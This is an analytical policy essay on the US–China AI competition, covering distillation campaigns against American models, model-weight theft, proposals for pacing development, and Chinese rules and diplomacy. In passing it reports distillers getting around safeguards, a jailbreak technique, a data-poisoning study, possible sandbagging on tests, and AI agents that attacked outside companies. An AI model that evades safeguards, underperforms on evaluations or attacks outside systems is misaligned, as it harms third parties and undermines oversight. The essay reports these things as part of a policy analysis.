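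In the autumn of 2026, American companies improved their defences against distillation, leaving Chinese laboratories with less to copy. Zhipu missed the planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of these defences, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The company did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month, and says a new design makes it as good as models three or four times its size. Washington also tightened the rules on rented chips that month, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of having less to copy.

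Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that defences against distillation mostly affect post-training, the later stage that refines a model for particular tasks, and so the releases between flagships. He expects limits on rented compute to hurt the big training runs for flagships. If he is right, an American release delay would slow Chinese updates quickly but do less to stop China from building larger models.

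The delay would also cost American companies money. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that when one company holds back a model, its rivals can win over its customers, investors and best researchers. A rule that delays all American companies equally mostly solves this problem, but they would still face foreign competition. ChinaTalk expects the companies to lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to China. That seems right as long as customers can keep paying for the models they already use. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours.

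Revenue is a poor guide to market share, though, because many Chinese models are free to download. If the public gap shrank to a month, a business could replace an American subscription with a Chinese open-weight model. The American company would lose revenue, and so have less money for chips later, even though no Chinese company had made a sale.

Release delays also do nothing about risks inside the laboratory. A model could break out of a test or help train a more dangerous successor months before the public saw it. IFP warns that a company with much better models than everyone else could gain a worrying amount of power. Under the nine-month rule, by contrast, a company would usually release a model before using it for research.

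### Whether China could manage without American models

If Chinese laboratories could no longer follow US ones, they might put more effort into original research. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has already banned his company's AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he thinks distillation can help China close the gap but makes it hard to overtake. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek made a similar point in 2024, saying China would "forever be a follower" unless it learned to be original. According to another report, though, ByteDance imposed the ban to avoid angering the White House.

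Chan told Congress that Chinese laboratories concentrate on making models efficient "largely out of necessity", because they are short of chips. A shortage of American models might likewise push them into research that they now leave to others. American restraint could therefore help China in the long run even if it slowed China down at first.

But original research needs a lot of compute. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Changing what a laboratory works on also takes time. AI Under Heaven cites a source who thinks DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. A six-month slowdown would probably end before such a change produced results, so the objection is much stronger against a ten-year pause.

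Not every Chinese laboratory depends on distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* criticizes people in Washington for talking as if the whole country distils, when Anthropic's February report accused only three laboratories. Laboratories that don't distil would lose less from a release delay, and one that kept up its pace could take the lead even if Chinese laboratories slowed down on average.

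Chinese chip supply may also grow. If China doubled its compute while America's stayed the same, the American lead before fast-following would shrink by 3.25 months, the same as if America had halved its own. Washington is currently trying to reduce China's supply. Rented compute makes up almost a quarter of that supply and smuggled chips another fifth, according to an IFP estimate in Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. If the top Chinese laboratories lost the same shares of their compute, losing the rented compute would add about 1.3 months to the American lead before fast-following, and losing both would add 2.8 months, enough to offset most of the effect of halving American compute.

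China is unlikely to lose all access to advanced computing power. Mint reports that middlemen may be able to rent compute in countries such as Japan and Kazakhstan, and that many of Nvidia's H200 chips are said to be in Hong Kong. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are also believed to have big stockpiles.

Over a longer period, what Huawei can make matters more. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that Huawei's Ascend 910B had a third of the computing performance of Nvidia's H100 but also cost a third as much. China could therefore make up for weaker chips by using more of them, if it could produce enough and connect them well. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 will be "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If they can, America will be less able to slow down afterwards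 without giving China the advantage.

### When a small gap becomes a large one

A three-month lead matters little at AI's present rate of progress. But if automated research made progress ten times faster, a country that reached this point three months before its rival would gain the equivalent of 30 months of today's progress in that time. A slowdown that cut the American lead from six months to three might therefore be fairly safe well before research is automated, but very dangerous just before. The AI Futures Project similarly argued in 2025 that if AI soon takes over AI research, small differences in enforcing chip export controls could decide whether America or China dominates the future.

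This is the best reason to worry about losing even a few months. The numbers above don't account for it, because they are based on the assumption that a doubling of compute is always worth the same. IFP notes that fully automated research might only keep the present trend going, in which case a short lead would stay short. Nobody knows which will happen, and a government that waited to find out might have used up its lead by then.

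Moving as fast as possible isn't a reliable way to stay ahead of China. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, so if they raced to build superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately. Slowing down while improving security could leave America with a larger lead when it matters most.

The timing of restraint matters for the same reason. The group thinks fixed quotas gain most of their extra time while AI is still fairly weak, but that extra time is more useful later, when the risks are greater and AI systems can help with safety research. It wants aggressive pacing by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Its members disagree about whether to start sooner.

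### How to end a slowdown

Leicht thinks that halting AI development and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder. He prefers pacing because a government that sets the speed of development can later raise it. The AI Futures Project likewise says that the United States could speed up and stay ahead if Chinese dominance became imminent.

The United States can pause and still stay ahead of China only if it resumes early enough. Suppose it takes *m* months to notice that China is catching up and *r* months to restart development, and that China advances at a fraction *u* of its normal speed in the meantime. If the United States has stopped completely, it must decide to resume while it still leads by *u* × (*m* + *r*) months. If each step takes three months, that is three months with China at half speed and six with China at full speed, and six months is about the entire current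 lead. A government that can't measure Chinese progress quickly therefore can't safely stop for long.

The gap between American and Chinese AI is hard to measure. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues that nobody can measure even the frontier. The AI Futures Project suggests an index like Epoch AI's that adds private tests and includes unreleased American models. Companies might train their models to do badly on the tests, though the group thinks auditors could probably catch them. American auditors have no access to unreleased Chinese models, so the Institute for Progress wants US intelligence agencies to collect more on foreign AI development and find ways to monitor compute from outside.

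Restarting could also be dangerous, because companies that were not allowed to train might spend the time collecting data and ideas, then use them all at once. The AI Futures Project calls unused compute "dry tinder" that could cause a very fast takeoff, though it worries about this less for a domestic slowdown than for a long international one. A government could reduce the danger by loosening its limits in steps, for example by lowering the tax on research compute a little each month. Writing the conditions for loosening into the law at the start would be wise, because an agency or a divided Congress might otherwise take months to agree that they had been met.

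Some signals would be good reasons to stop slowing down:

- Chinese models come within the *u* × (*m* + *r*) months of the best American models on private tests, counting models that no one has released.
- A Chinese laboratory shows an important ability that no released American model has. It can't have distilled that ability, so China depends less on following than the estimates assume.
- A Chinese laboratory finishes a frontier training run on Chinese chips, or China's supply of compute starts growing much faster than America's.
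- Chinese progress speeds up while American progress slows, which could mean that automated research has begun to work there.

The AI Futures Project would relax its proposed limits if China accelerated, and keep or tighten them if China adopted similar ones. Long delays to Chinese flagship models would give America more room to slow down. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times.

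The theft of an American frontier model would make it harder to judge whether US laboratories should speed up. It could eliminate the American lead overnight, which would be a reason to move faster. But if the thieves still had access, they could take the next model as well, so faster American development would also accelerate China.

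## How American advances reach Chinese laboratories

If Chinese laboratories could copy every American model six months after its release, they would never be more than six months behind in released models, however fast American laboratories worked. Faster American progress would make a six-month lead more valuable, but it would also speed up China. Some people who want America to stay ahead therefore worry more about leaks than about safety rules. Whether they are right depends on what leaks and what Chinese laboratories can do with it.

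### Stolen weights

Stealing a frontier model's weights would benefit China more than any other single theft, because it could then use the model without having built it. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, estimates that a leading model's weights fill several terabytes, which makes them hard but not impossible to smuggle out of a company's computers. Toner sat on OpenAI's board until 2023 and now runs a research centre at Georgetown University.

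Toner names no case in which China obtained the weights of a frontier model, and neither does Mahmood's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (2026). Mahmood, who works at the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, relays a report that employees of American AI companies think foreign states regularly steal model weights. Some joke that their company is "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying. This is only office rumour, but a company might not notice a theft, or might not want to announce one.

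The usual yardstick for protecting weights comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It defines five security levels by the attackers that a company could probably keep out:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers making a moderate effort.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. Ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers.
5. Those hackers' top-priority operations.

When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said it aimed to stop criminal groups but not governments that specifically targeted the company, which is about the third level at best. Its decision in late 2026 to postpone a training run, partly to protect its weights, suggests that it still wasn't satisfied with its security. Toner says RAND found that companies could make many improvements immediately, but that resisting more sophisticated attackers would take years of investment.

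Stolen weights are no use without chips to run them. With about a fifth of America's compute, China could run about a fifth as many copies of a stolen model. This would matter a lot if China wanted to automate AI research, which takes huge numbers of copies, and much less if it wanted to break into a few important networks. The weights also don't include the methods for training the next model, so American laboratories would start to pull ahead again unless China stole from them again.

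### Stolen research secrets

Research secrets are easier to steal than model weights, because a valuable secret may be only a sentence or two long. Toner lists three thefts. In 2023 someone got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to the leading American laboratories. Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer at Google, committed the third theft.

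In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Ding of stealing Google's trade secrets in 2022 and 2023. He was the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Much of what he took concerned Google's own AI chips. Mahmood quotes him boasting of experience with Google's platform of 10,000 chips: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Mahmood also says that Ding worked with Chinese intelligence officers, which Toner's account does not mention.

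Advanced chip designs are of limited use to a country that can't manufacture the chips. Knowing how to make thousands of chips work together could be worth more, since Chinese developers have struggled with that. But neither account says that any Chinese laboratory trained a better model thanks to Ding, and Toner does not say who was behind the other two thefts. Her cases are good evidence that American secrets are poorly protected, but much weaker evidence of how much China has gained.

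### The distillation accusations

Distillation has left far more evidence, because it takes place on the American companies' own servers. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its reply. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. The three companies had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

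OpenAI and Google disclosed similar activity that month. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions, according to Just Security. Google described a campaign of 100,000 queries but did not name a culprit.

In June, Anthropic told senators that Alibaba had made nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts since April, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. Its September report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), named seven laboratories and gave much larger numbers:

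| Laboratory | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | not accused | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
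| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total | – |
| SenseTime | not accused | no total | – |

The September figures add up to about 190 million, nearly 12 times the February total. Some of the increase may come from better detection. The Alibaba figure overlaps with the one in the June letter, so adding the two would double-count the overlap.

Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers its answers, and saved the exchanges for training. This also leaked information to Anthropic, including working login details for a Russian government database in one request that DeepSeek forwarded.

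In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a memo that actors, most of them Chinese, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He promised to share information with the American companies and help them coordinate their defences (ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*). Lawfare doubted that this would frighten Chinese laboratories. In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies and said Beijing probably knew about their activities (MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*).

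China's Commerce Ministry called the agencies' charges groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the charges to suppress Chinese companies. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry said that distillation was common practice everywhere and that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The state-backed Global Times complained in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had published no evidence.

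Outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs, and the company competes with the laboratories it accuses. But three American companies have reported the same thing, and the ministry spent much of its statement defending distillation as normal, which suggests that Chinese companies do it. The ministry's charge of a double standard is only partly fair, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many models for anyone to use, whereas Anthropic forbids rivals to train on Claude's answers and doesn't sell Claude in China.

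### Whether the new defences work

Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, according to ChinaTalk. OpenAI says its testers used to recover a model's hidden reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts and now succeed in under 1 per cent. Both companies are reporting on their own work, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards.

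Even if defences cut a distiller's data by 99 per cent, the distiller might have plenty left. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites Nathan Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges in the February report contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. At that rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain between 1.4 trillion and 3.8 trillion. One per cent of that is 14 billion to 38 billion tokens, or two to six times the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used for R1's worked examples. The remaining data would probably be less useful per token, though, because the defences also hide more of the model's reasoning.

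Hiding a model's reasoning does the least to prevent copying of its programming skills. Customers still see the finished code and many of the steps that led to it, and a laboratory can test which code works. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese laboratories have copied more in programming than in any other area.

Distillers blocked by one company can also turn to another. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to extract the cyber abilities of its Fable model, gave up, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because Zhipu's staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. Strong defences at one American laboratory therefore do little to protect the national lead if another's model is nearly as good and easier to copy. Coordination would help, but CNAS notes that legal constraints and privacy rules stop companies from sharing what they see in real time.

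### Staff and publications

Much knowledge also reaches China through researchers who change jobs and take their methods with them. Toner says research secrets frequently move between companies and countries this way. Mahmood cites an estimate that about 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American companies took their first degree in China. He worries that Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services. He also quotes a former researcher's warning that somebody could offer an employee $100 million to join a Chinese laboratory.

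Mahmood doesn't say how many researchers have left. A Chinese degree is poor evidence of disloyalty, and researchers who hold one are part of the reason America leads. Beijing also seems to worry about losing talent, since DeepSeek's researchers have reportedly had to hand in their passports.

Laboratories also learn from what others publish. Google researchers, for example, introduced distillation in a public paper in 2015. If America stopped publishing, China would slow somewhat, but so would America's own universities and start-ups, and American laboratories would learn less from one another.

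### Is distillation the main channel?

A September advisory from American security agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reports. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason that Chinese laboratories keep up. She says that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of development but can't reproduce a whole model, and that Chinese researchers are "genuinely innovative". Kratsios himself said that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

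A proper test of how much distillation helps would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without distilled data. CNAS says that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It points instead to the companies' behaviour, arguing that if distillation were not worthwhile, putting so much effort into it would be "a remarkable strategic error". That effort is good evidence that distillation is worth more than it costs. But fake accounts and subscriptions are cheap compared with a training run, so companies would use distillation even for a modest benefit.

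Mahmood argues that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones so consistently that copying is a better explanation than independent research. Copying would produce that pattern, but so would learning from published work or consistently having less compute.

ByteDance had the best Chinese model on Arena's leaderboard in March 2026, yet neither Anthropic nor the security agencies accused it of distilling, and its founder has reportedly banned the practice. ByteDance has more chips than most Chinese laboratories, and it may have learned indirectly from rivals' distilled models. Still, its success makes it hard to believe that distilling is the only way a Chinese laboratory can keep up. The Institute for Progress's estimate that distillation recovers half of the American lead is plausible for the laboratories that rely on it most, but probably too high for the others.

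### What tighter security would gain and cost

Leaks shorten the American lead and also make AI more dangerous. Anthropic found in its own experiments that a model distilled from Claude can help with dangerous tasks in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about them, while Claude's safeguards do not carry over. Security also protects a model from sabotage. Mahmood cites a study in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to corrupt the behaviour of a model with 13 billion weights.

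Companies have too little reason to pay for all this themselves, because the country would bear much of the harm from a theft. Mahmood therefore wants the government to work with the industry on strong security standards for all frontier developers. Although he is deeply worried about China, his argument contradicts the claim that almost any mandatory safety rule helps Beijing.

A rough calculation supports him. Suppose the theft of America's best model would shorten the country's lead by six months. A security rule that delayed American laboratories by six days, the high estimate for a 2 per cent rise in training costs, would then preserve more of the lead than it used up if it cut the chance of such a theft by more than about 3 percentage points (6 days out of 180). A rule that caused a six-week delay like Anthropic's would have to cut the chance by more than about 23 points, if every leading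 laboratory had to wait that long and only the lead mattered. Security that causes only a few days' delay is therefore an easy choice for anyone who fears China, but very strict security might not be.

There are no good measurements of how much strict security slows research. Researchers who can't see their colleagues' results may repeat failed experiments, and a company that refused to hire anyone born in China would lose some of its best people. Toner warns that aggressive measures against distillation would block legitimate customers and could divert effort from other threats, such as hackers and disloyal employees.

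Opponents of safety rules could also object that reports and outside evaluators create new ways for secrets to leak. Toner answers that regulators mostly need to know a company's test results, the goals it trains its models to pursue, why it thinks the models are safe, and how far AI is automating its research. This information overlaps little with the methods and data a rival would want. Where it does overlap, an auditor can work inside the company's offices under a confidentiality agreement.

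Rivals can start distilling a model within days of its release, so Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, proposes giving the Pentagon exclusive access to important new models before the public gets them, to preserve the American military's advantage. Companies would be paid for the revenue they lose during the delay.

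## Whether China would restrain its own AI development

Better security would keep some American research out of Chinese hands, but it wouldn't make a Chinese laboratory choose to slow down. In 2023 Rounds wanted evidence that China would pause before America did. In September 2026, four days before Amodei's essay, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The think tank points out that his statement leaves open what he would do if China agreed to pause.

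Bessent may be right, but Washington has never publicly offered to slow down on condition that Beijing does the same, so all the evidence is indirect. That evidence also differs considerably between Chinese leaders' statements, Chinese law and the conduct of Chinese companies.

### What Chinese leaders and scientists say

Chinese leaders often talk about keeping AI under control. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that you can't step on the accelerator with confidence if the brakes don't work. Three months later, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. In 2026 he opened the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body Beijing promotes as its own forum for AI governance, with a speech urging countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control".

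Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has found many Chinese definitions of "loss of control", according to the Center for American Progress. The phrase can describe a chatbot that insults the Communist Party or an agent that copies itself onto somebody else's servers. We can't tell from a speech that mentions control which of these Xi is worried about.

The think tank argues that the Party has selfish reasons to worry about both, since an AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. But the think tank also suspects that Beijing trusts itself to manage Chinese laboratories and mainly fears that an American one will rush out a dangerous model. If so, Beijing has a good reason to want American restraint and a much weaker one to restrain its own companies.

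China's main diplomatic text on AI, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, contains little about restraint. The government published it at a Shanghai conference in July 2025. Most of its 13 points are about infrastructure, data, open-source software, industry and help for poorer countries. The point on safety calls for risk assessments, testing, different rules for different levels of risk, and sharing information about threats, but it doesn't propose slowing development or limiting compute.

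Chinese scientists have gone much further. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western researchers, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This is close to the speed limit on recursive self-improvement that Amodei proposed more than two years later. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, participants in the same series of dialogues asked governments for verifiable red lines. These statements show that the idea has respected supporters in China, but they don't commit the Chinese government to anything.

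### What Chinese rules require

China regulates AI companies quite heavily, but mostly for reasons other than preventing catastrophe. Its main binding rules on generative AI, in effect since August 2023, require companies to keep their services in line with "core socialist values", use lawful training data and protect users' privacy. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks that companies should look for, including discrimination, unfair competition, breaches of privacy and incitement to subversion.

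The 2023 rules restrict releases but don't limit the pace of development. They don't apply to research, or to systems that the public in China can't use, so a Chinese laboratory could train the most capable model in the world without breaking them, as long as it kept the model to itself.

Later rules have the same emphasis. Since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content. Rules on services that imitate human companions followed in July 2026. The draft of those rules would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a person take over if a user threatened suicide. These are real harms and the rules may well reduce them, but the companion rules would not cover an AI that could help someone make a bioweapon unless it also imitated a human companion.

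The government's AI Safety Governance Framework does deal with catastrophic risk, though companies don't have to follow it. A national standards committee published it in September 2024 and revised it a year later. It covers the use of AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and the possibility of AI escaping human control. The revised version adds more on grading risks by severity and on the dangers of open-source models.

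| Measure | Date | Binding? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules | 2023 | Yes | Political content, data, privacy |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | 2024, revised 2025 | No | Includes weapons and loss of control |
| Labelling rules | 2025 | Yes | Deception by AI-generated content |
| Rules on human-like services | 2026 | Yes | Emotional dependence, self-harm, minors |

Chinese regulators often publish guidance before they write binding standards, so the framework could be an early draft of something stricter. China still has no comprehensive AI law, although Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Congress hasn't passed a law on catastrophic AI risk either, so Beijing doesn't compare especially badly with Washington, though California and New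 York have done more than both.

The content rules are still relevant to restraint because they show what the Chinese state can do. Its regulators already register AI services, examine them before launch and can hold them back for months, as they did with Baidu's chatbot. The Party has not decided to slow frontier development, but if it did, it would find this easier to enforce than a US president, who has to get past Congress, the courts and fifty states.

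### What Chinese companies do

Some Chinese companies have made promises about AI safety, but nobody enforces them. Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments to test their models and keep safety teams.

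Chinese developers publish much less than the leading American ones about whether their models could help with weapons or cyberattacks. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek and Zhipu an F in its July 2025 safety index. By December both had risen to a D, and Alibaba got a D minus. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest, with a C plus, while Meta and xAI got Ds, about the same as the Chinese companies. The index partly rewards disclosure, so a company that tests its models without disclosing it gets little credit.

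The best Chinese testing comes from outside the main companies. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, worked with the consultancy Concordia AI on a framework of red lines for frontier models. It then tested Chinese and American models for abilities such as self-replication and help with biological weapons, and reported in July 2025 that none had crossed a red line. China therefore has people who can run these tests, but no rule that makes DeepSeek or Moonshot run them and act on the results.

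Independent tests of Chinese models are less reassuring. In CAISI's September 2025 tests, a common technique for bypassing safeguards worked far more often on DeepSeek's most secure model than on American ones. American and British officials put Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities. By releasing the model's weights, Moonshot gave everyone permanent access to abilities that American companies had recently been guarding quite closely.

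A government preparing to restrain frontier AI would probably begin with open weights, because they can't be recalled once released. Beijing has so far made openness central to its AI diplomacy instead. The Center for American Progress says some experts took Xi's remarks about control as a hint of future limits. Alibaba's decision to sell its newest model by subscription isn't evidence of such limits, since a company has commercial reasons to stop giving away its best product.

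The state wants everybody to use AI. The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 set targets of over 70 per cent penetration for AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. Transformer notes that China's economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The Chinese term for AGI can also be translated as "general-purpose AI", which sounds much less momentous. Yao and Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to AGI, think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world, so they don't expect larger language models to be enough.

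This could have a similar effect on the frontier to restraint if it takes chips away from training, though none of it is restraint. The AI Futures Project wants to force American companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute for outside customers. A country that was short of chips and desperate to put AI into every factory might move some way towards that without any safety rule. But it could also use the money from those customers to buy more chips, so the effect might not last.

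### The reaction to the call for pacing

In views Qi collected for the Global Times, Chinese commentators mostly took Amodei's September essay as an attempt to hold China back. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, thought that American officials wanted to preserve their country's dominance and that American companies wanted to stop competitors from narrowing the gap. He saw no real conflict between Amodei's camp and Johnson's. Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments hadn't given them an overwhelming lead.

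They had a point, since Amodei's plan did include tighter chip controls and a lead "as large as possible". But Ma's prediction that "no company will actually slow down" has held up less well. Anthropic postponed a training run by at least six weeks. By December both Amodei and Altman said that their companies had slowed internal development, and Altman said this had put his company at a real competitive disadvantage. Outsiders can't fully check either claim.

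The Global Times is a state-backed newspaper and chooses experts whose views suit the government. The government's own reply was vaguer. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would hamper global governance. He called for open and inclusive development but didn't say whether China would ever slow down.

The clearest answer came at a Hong Kong forum that Free Press Journal described in December. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators shouldn't curb progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who runs a national institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests.

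Although this was a rejection of pacing, Gao would accept restrictions on systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Some forms of recursive self-improvement would presumably fit that description. Gong wanted compulsory incident reports and cited civil aviation, also Amodei's favourite comparison, as an industry where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits set for it. If he is right, limits that apply only once a system has become dangerous could come too late. The three seem much closer to a deal on dangerous systems than to one on the pace of development.

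Chinese officials and academics have also set conditions for talks. In late August, a post from the state broadcaster CCTV, relayed by the Center for American Progress, said Washington should distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition and show that its rules also bind American companies. The think tank says the second condition has mostly been met, because the administration has restricted the release of several American models while exempting Chinese open-weight ones.

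In a syndicated report carried by NDTV, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University said that China wants political trust first and would also like Washington to lift export controls and stop blacklisting Chinese companies. Lifting the controls would be a very large concession, because most of the American lead comes from compute. The United States would have little to fall back on if it gave up its chip controls in return for a promise to slow down and China broke that promise.

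### The incident channel and the AI dialogue

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI in May 2024, under Biden. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the Trump administration held AI talks with China, led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. China's Commerce Ministry called them the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

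Trump and Xi then met in Washington. China's Foreign Ministry said that they had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to set up a "China-US AI Dialogue" about risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The White House also described a channel and a dialogue, but it called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "Super Intelligence", instead of "artificial intelligence". Beijing said that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*), which suggests that it doesn't intend to use the term itself.

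Neither statement mentions slowing down. As InfoCom noted, the White House didn't say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to share. These gaps would matter if, for example, an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company. Beijing would want to know within hours whether this was an accident or an attack, and the channel would help only if the two sides had already agreed to answer such questions truthfully.

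华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, suggested that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what consequences a side would face for failing to report. The post also proposed giving more countries a say, which Washington is unlikely to welcome.

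Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to the more general Chinese account, the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. That account mentioned no specific limits on military systems (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to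 keep humans in charge of military AI*.

At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed any global regulation that would control or restrain the technology (Interfax-Ukraine). The claim that China would refuse a mutual slowdown is incomplete without the fact that the American president has publicly refused one.

The leaders discussed AI in November, but it is less clear whether the officials' dialogue took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had scheduled it for 27 November. Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, still treated it as upcoming and proposed that it next address what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government appears to have announced afterwards that it took place. In December, Free Press Journal reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear,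 and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen.

Even a successful dialogue would fall far short of a pause. Kyle Chan, quoted in The Straits Times before the Shenzhen summit, thought a "grand bargain" or an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

### Four readings of China's behaviour

Public evidence gives little support to the belief, held by some Americans, that China is racing to superintelligence and would never stop. Beijing hasn't pooled the country's chips, its plans focus on using AI, and Chinese companies publish models that a government in such a race would want to keep secret. A hidden programme is possible, but it would need a great many chips, which China is short of.

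The evidence best fits the view that China is following closely while concentrating on using AI. This explains why Gao and Gong reject a slowdown but accept incident reports, and why the binding rules cover products but not training. The arrangement isn't stable, however. Chinese leaders might well start racing if they came to believe that America was about to win for good, or that they could get ahead themselves.

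China would probably slow down to some extent if America did, because its laboratories would have fewer new American models to copy. Negotiators shouldn't mistake this for chosen restraint, because a laboratory that slows down for lack of American models will speed up again as soon as it finds another way forward.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after their agents attacked outside companies, and both later said they had slowed development. No Chinese laboratory is known to have followed. Zhipu did delay a flagship model, but reportedly because it lacked compute and distilled data. This is only weak evidence that China would not reciprocate American restraint, because the American pauses were short, Beijing had no way to check them, and nobody had asked China to match them.

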